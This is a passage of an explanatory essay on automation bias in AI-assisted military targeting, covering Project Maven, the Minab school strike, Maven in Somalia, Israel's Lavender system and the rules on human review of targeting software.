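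In the 2023 mammography experiment, for example, the AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, and inexperienced radiologists were right 62% of the time. If the AI had been wrong on only 1 in 100 images, and they had responded to its right and wrong ratings as they did in the experiment, they would have been right 79.1% of the time. Even if the better AI had made them so trusting that they never caught an error, they would have been right 78.9% of the time.

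The table's last row shows how habits that work well with an aid that is rarely wrong can be disastrous if conditions change and nobody notices. Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful, even though a crew may be able to recover from 400 small mistakes but not from one wrong shot.

### From radiologists to military operators

The pattern across experience levels probably carries over best, because it follows from the ideal rule. The West Point cadets also fit this pattern, since they recognised aircraft better than the public and followed wrong advice less often. The percentages should not carry over, because they depend on the images, the error rate and what happens after a mistake.

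In screening, several steps separate a mark on a scan from any harm to the patient. In PRAIM, about 42 of every 1,000 women returned for further tests, ten had a biopsy and six had cancer, so most false alarms ended with another scan. A military unit that uses AI to choose where to point a second sensor can also check a detection before acting on it, but a crew that fires on the AI's label has no later test to correct a mistake.

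Operators also have different amounts of time to decide. PRAIM radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the images the AI rated most suspicious, and a panel could discuss the case afterwards. A Patriot crew may have a minute or less. An alert that appears only after the operator has made a judgement would be hard to fit into that time, though it might suit an analyst who studies drone images over several hours.

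Screening programmes can also measure their own errors, but military units often lack the feedback to do this. Biopsies show which recalls were right, and many missed cancers are found within two years as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. A programme can use these results to find out whether a software update has made the AI worse.

An enemy, unlike a tumour, can study a detector and exploit its weaknesses. Suppose a particular camouflage pattern causes an AI to make errors but appears in only one image out of 10,000. An enemy who discovers this can paint the pattern on every vehicle, and the error rate measured in testing will no longer apply. Operators who have learned from long experience to trust the AI would then be relying heavily on it when it was least reliable. Every console with the same software would also have the same weakness, so a second crew could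 see the same wrong label and mistake it for independent confirmation.

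## What is known about reliance on AI targeting systems in war, and what do the rules require?

Researchers know much less about military users of AI than about radiologists, because armed forces seldom publish how often a targeting system was right or how often its users overruled it. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed officials and from counts of civilian deaths. According to those officials, some American staff expected their targeting software to catch outdated intelligence before a missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. The software gave no warning, and its maker says finding such errors was not its responsibility.

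### What Maven gives its users

The Pentagon's Project Maven has two main parts, as Shabibi explains in *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars. Computer-vision algorithms look for objects in drone video and other imagery. Palantir's Maven Smart System then brings many sources of data into one display. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

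Maven users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the system can also suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, meaning that it prepares choices that people still have to approve.

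Those people may be several steps away from any sensor. With live drone video, a network draws a box around a shape, other software combines the box with further reports, and the result appears on a map. This resembles the path from a radar echo to a track. The process is slower for a building on a target list. A satellite photographs it, an analyst decides what it is, someone records that judgement in a database, planners load the entry into Maven, and a ranking turns it into a recommended target, by which time the photograph may be ten years old.

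Maven's object recognition software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, while soldiers managed 84%. Bloomberg reported both figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in early 2024, two years before the war with Iran, and the 60% is the most quoted figure for the software's accuracy. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an article in The Intercept, puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures come from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

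None of the figures describes the software that American forces used in 2026. The 60% is also only a hit rate, so it doesn't show how often a reported tank was real. And object recognition matters little in a strike on a fixed building that people had put on a list years earlier.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults (Cohen, 2026, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

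The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base form one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026). An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

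Within two weeks, sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings told Cohen and colleagues that the mistake began with outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The sources said US Central Command, which conducted the strike, had used that information to create the target coordinates.

Albergotti's report followed a week later and blamed people rather than AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told him that the base would have been a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance, and had probably come from a list the United States had compiled over decades. The military was then using AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that software would have been unlikely to make this error, and that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it.

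In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg a fuller account. They agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The site, which the database still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken staff hours, but Maven did much of the work in several minutes.

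Both accounts could be true. People may have wrongly classified the building long before Maven handled it, as Albergotti's sources say, and staff may still have relied too much on Maven afterwards, when they had a last chance to notice the mistake.

At least one analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. This weakens the argument that AI would have prevented the strike by spotting what people missed. Image-comparison software would have found the same changes, and its warning would have been just as useless if it had been recorded in the same system.

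The officials also said that no one from the military's teams for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this building.

### What the Pentagon has not explained

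All of this comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and by September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, Cohen reported that commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. The investigation's findings had reached Central Command in April.

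The Pentagon then planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained language to force the report's release. The Los Angeles Times reported that a United Nations fact-finding mission had concluded that the United States failed in its duty to take every feasible step to check the target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

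Public accounts of the AI's role are still incomplete. They do not show whether Maven's software ranked the school above other sites or only displayed an order that planners had chosen. Albergotti's military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, which reviewers could request if they noticed an anomaly. It is also unclear whether a language model summarised any document about the site. Nobody has said how long the last reviewer looked at the target or what was on the screen.

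### Relying on a warning that never came

The clearest evidence about reliance at Minab concerns problems with the intelligence that Maven did not report. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who could not explain why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

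If Maven had no check for outdated intelligence, the absence of a warning was no evidence that the intelligence was current. In the terms of the ideal rule, a check that never reports anything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, so the likelihood ratio of no warning is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 1. Someone who thought the school was 2% likely to be a mistaken target should have thought the same after Maven flagged nothing. Taking the lack of a warning as reassurance would have been a form of automation bias, because it meant relying on an alarm that didn't exist.

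Patriot crews in 2003 had a similar problem, since they believed their software would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. Training could correct this with fairly little effort by listing the checks that the software does not make.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Users would also need to know how many anomalies the functions had missed before they could judge how much reassurance to take when nothing is flagged.

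### Early Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of an earlier use of Maven. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven's algorithms to Somalia in December 2017, at an air base where American special forces were stationed. The analysis compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after.

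| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Airwars compiles its records from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and documents that journalists have obtained, as The Intercept (2020) described. It grades reports of civilian harm. For the American campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents with at least fair evidence. American forces have confirmed five, so official figures alone would be too small for a before-and-after comparison.

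Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes with reported civilian harm also rose, from only about nine of 64 to somewhat more than 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

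Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since finding more targets faster was one of its aims. But the rules also changed in 2017, when the Trump administration designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Nation's 2019 article *Death From Above* explains that American forces could then attack anyone they deemed a member of the militant group Al Shabab, whereas previously a target also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept itself names the looser rules, approval at lower levels of command and greater use of private contractors as other factors.

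The new rules took effect several months before Maven arrived, so some of the "before" strikes also took place under them. Splitting the "before" period at the rule change would help separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven, but it would leave even fewer strikes to compare. Comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months would be much better, but the military keeps the number of AI-aided strikes secret.

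On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike on a pickup truck killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Pentagon's inquiry, which The Intercept published in *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), described confused staff, some of them inexperienced, who watched live footage of the truck and mistook the woman and child for a man. The before-and-after comparison counts these deaths in the Maven period whether or not any algorithm examined the footage.

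The Intercept published the analysis as Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The headline is accurate, and so is the claim beneath it that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. The article acknowledges this limit, calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

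Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is better documented. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

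If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the error was in judging who was inside. Software that finds objects people have overlooked gives them more of these judgements to make, and at Barisha the commander had to make this one during a raid.

### How Israeli officers reviewed targets in Gaza

Accounts from Gaza describe more directly how people reviewed a machine's suggestions. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that a check of a sample had found about 90% of its marks correct. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm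 that the target was a man.

At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who should not have been on it. Checking the target's sex could remove only the women among them. Reviewers who did this check perfectly might still have approved nearly every man the system had wrongly marked, so more time would have helped only if they had spent it on other evidence.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and military directives.

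The two accounts are partly about different things. The military described the procedure that analysts were supposed to follow, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did under pressure. Neither six people's accounts nor a written procedure can establish how a whole organisation behaved. Records of how long each review took and what the reviewer opened would show how often practice matched the procedure.

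### Does faster targeting leave too little time to check?

More than 1,000 Iranian targets came under attack in the first 24 hours of the war. A commentary in War on the Rocks divides that time by the number of strikes to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision, and argues that review processes were not built for that pace. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

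The 86 seconds measure how quickly missiles arrived, which can differ greatly from the time people had to review each target. Twenty teams working in parallel could have spent almost half an hour on each target that day. Planners had also chosen many targets long before. The better evidence of haste at Minab is the officials' statement that the order for an overwhelming attack left less time to finalise targets.

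The opposing argument is that software can catch what overloaded analysts miss. An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI inside the process to challenge each recommendation, constantly testing it against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Palantir's new checks are a limited version of this idea.

Such a check could save time. In an invented example, five of the 1,000 targets on a list are out of date. The software flags 80% of the outdated entries and 5% of the sound ones, giving four correct flags and about 50 false ones. Reviewers who had 86 seconds for each of the 1,000 targets could instead spend about 27 minutes on each of the 54 flagged ones. Only 7% of the flags would be right, but a reviewer with that much time and a current satellite photograph could probably tell which. Nobody would examine the fifth outdated target, because the software did not flag it.

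Commanders may also use the saved time to attack more targets. Suppose a manual review of 1,000 targets finds three of the five outdated entries and misses two. A faster process that handles 10,000 targets and finds 80% of the 50 outdated entries would miss ten. It would be half as likely to get each target wrong, but it would still send missiles to five times as many wrong places. Albergotti, who is generally optimistic about automation, similarly warns that it could "make deadly errors at scale".

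Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Albergotti that he wanted future training to find the right balance between people and machines. He also saw a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

### The records that would settle it

Three kinds of record would show whether reviewers catch a targeting system's errors. Existing targeting software could probably log most of this information, as the German breast-screening programme did with radiologists' reading times.

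The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, but on its own it reveals little about whether they reject the right ones. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 50, they may have caught half the errors, or they may have rejected 50 at random and caught about five. The override rate is 5% in both cases. Investigators therefore need separate rates for right and wrong recommendations, so they have to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Officers could measure both rates in an exercise by planting known errors, without waiting for a real strike to go wrong.

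Investigators could use review times to test the claim about speed by checking whether quick reviews let more errors through. A useful log would include when the reviewer opened the underlying image, how old the image was and whether the reviewer looked at anything else. Investigators would have to compare similar targets, because reviewers spend longer on difficult ones, which may also be the ones they most often get wrong.

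Error rates by confidence level would show whether the system's scores can be trusted. Each theatre needs its own figures because scores can become unreliable in new conditions, as happened in the Air Force's target-recognition program when the sensor changed. An entry like the one for the Minab school may have had no score. For such entries, error rates by age of the intelligence would be more useful, and could help a commander decide which targets needed a new photograph.

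These records also have to be available after the strike. War on the Rocks points out that after a mistaken American drone attack in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how a system nominates targets, reviewers will not be able to do the same after the next mistaken strike.

### What the rules say about training, testing and automation bias

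The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 edition applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators' training must cover what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Developers must test the weapon in realistic environments against an enemy who adapts, and must make its interface easy for trained operators to understand.

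The directive is a poor fit for Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them. People had approved the coordinates for the Tomahawks that hit the school, so the strike involved human judgement. The directive does not specify how good that judgement must be when it relies on a list prepared by software.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also test these systems rigorously throughout their working lives.

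A UN group of government experts has been drafting text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Earlier drafts listed user training and steps to reduce automation bias among the possible safeguards. In November 2026, states were deciding whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Bot Mutiny, summarising The Intercept, reports that the treaty would not cover systems such as Maven, because the UN definition requires a single system to both select and strike a target. The US deputy secretary of defense had announced that Maven would become a program of record, which secures its long-term use across the military.

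British policy covers AI throughout defence, including decision support. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that the system is demonstrably reliable. JSP 936, a 2024 directive, sets out how defence organisations must apply these principles. In British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. Both advisers could still be relying on the same outdated data.

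None of these texts sets a measurable standard for reliance. They set no minimum review time, no limit on how many wrong recommendations a trained operator may accept, and no maximum age for the intelligence behind a target. A government could defend this omission because the same limits would not suit both a missile defence crew with ten seconds to decide and a planner with two days. But without a standard, a service can treat whatever training it provides as "appropriate", and a command can comply without testing whether its staff notice errors.

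A standard could specify a test and leave the pass mark to each command. For example, staff might have to find a set share of planted errors before they work on real targets, and repeat the test after every major software update. The West Point survey showed that simple pictures of aircraft are enough to measure how often military trainees follow wrong advice.

The UN mission applied to Minab the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. That duty also has no numerical standard, and what is feasible depends partly on the tools available. When an analyst needed hours to compare old and new satellite images, a command with 1,000 targets could plausibly say it had no time. That excuse is harder to accept once software can make the comparison in minutes.
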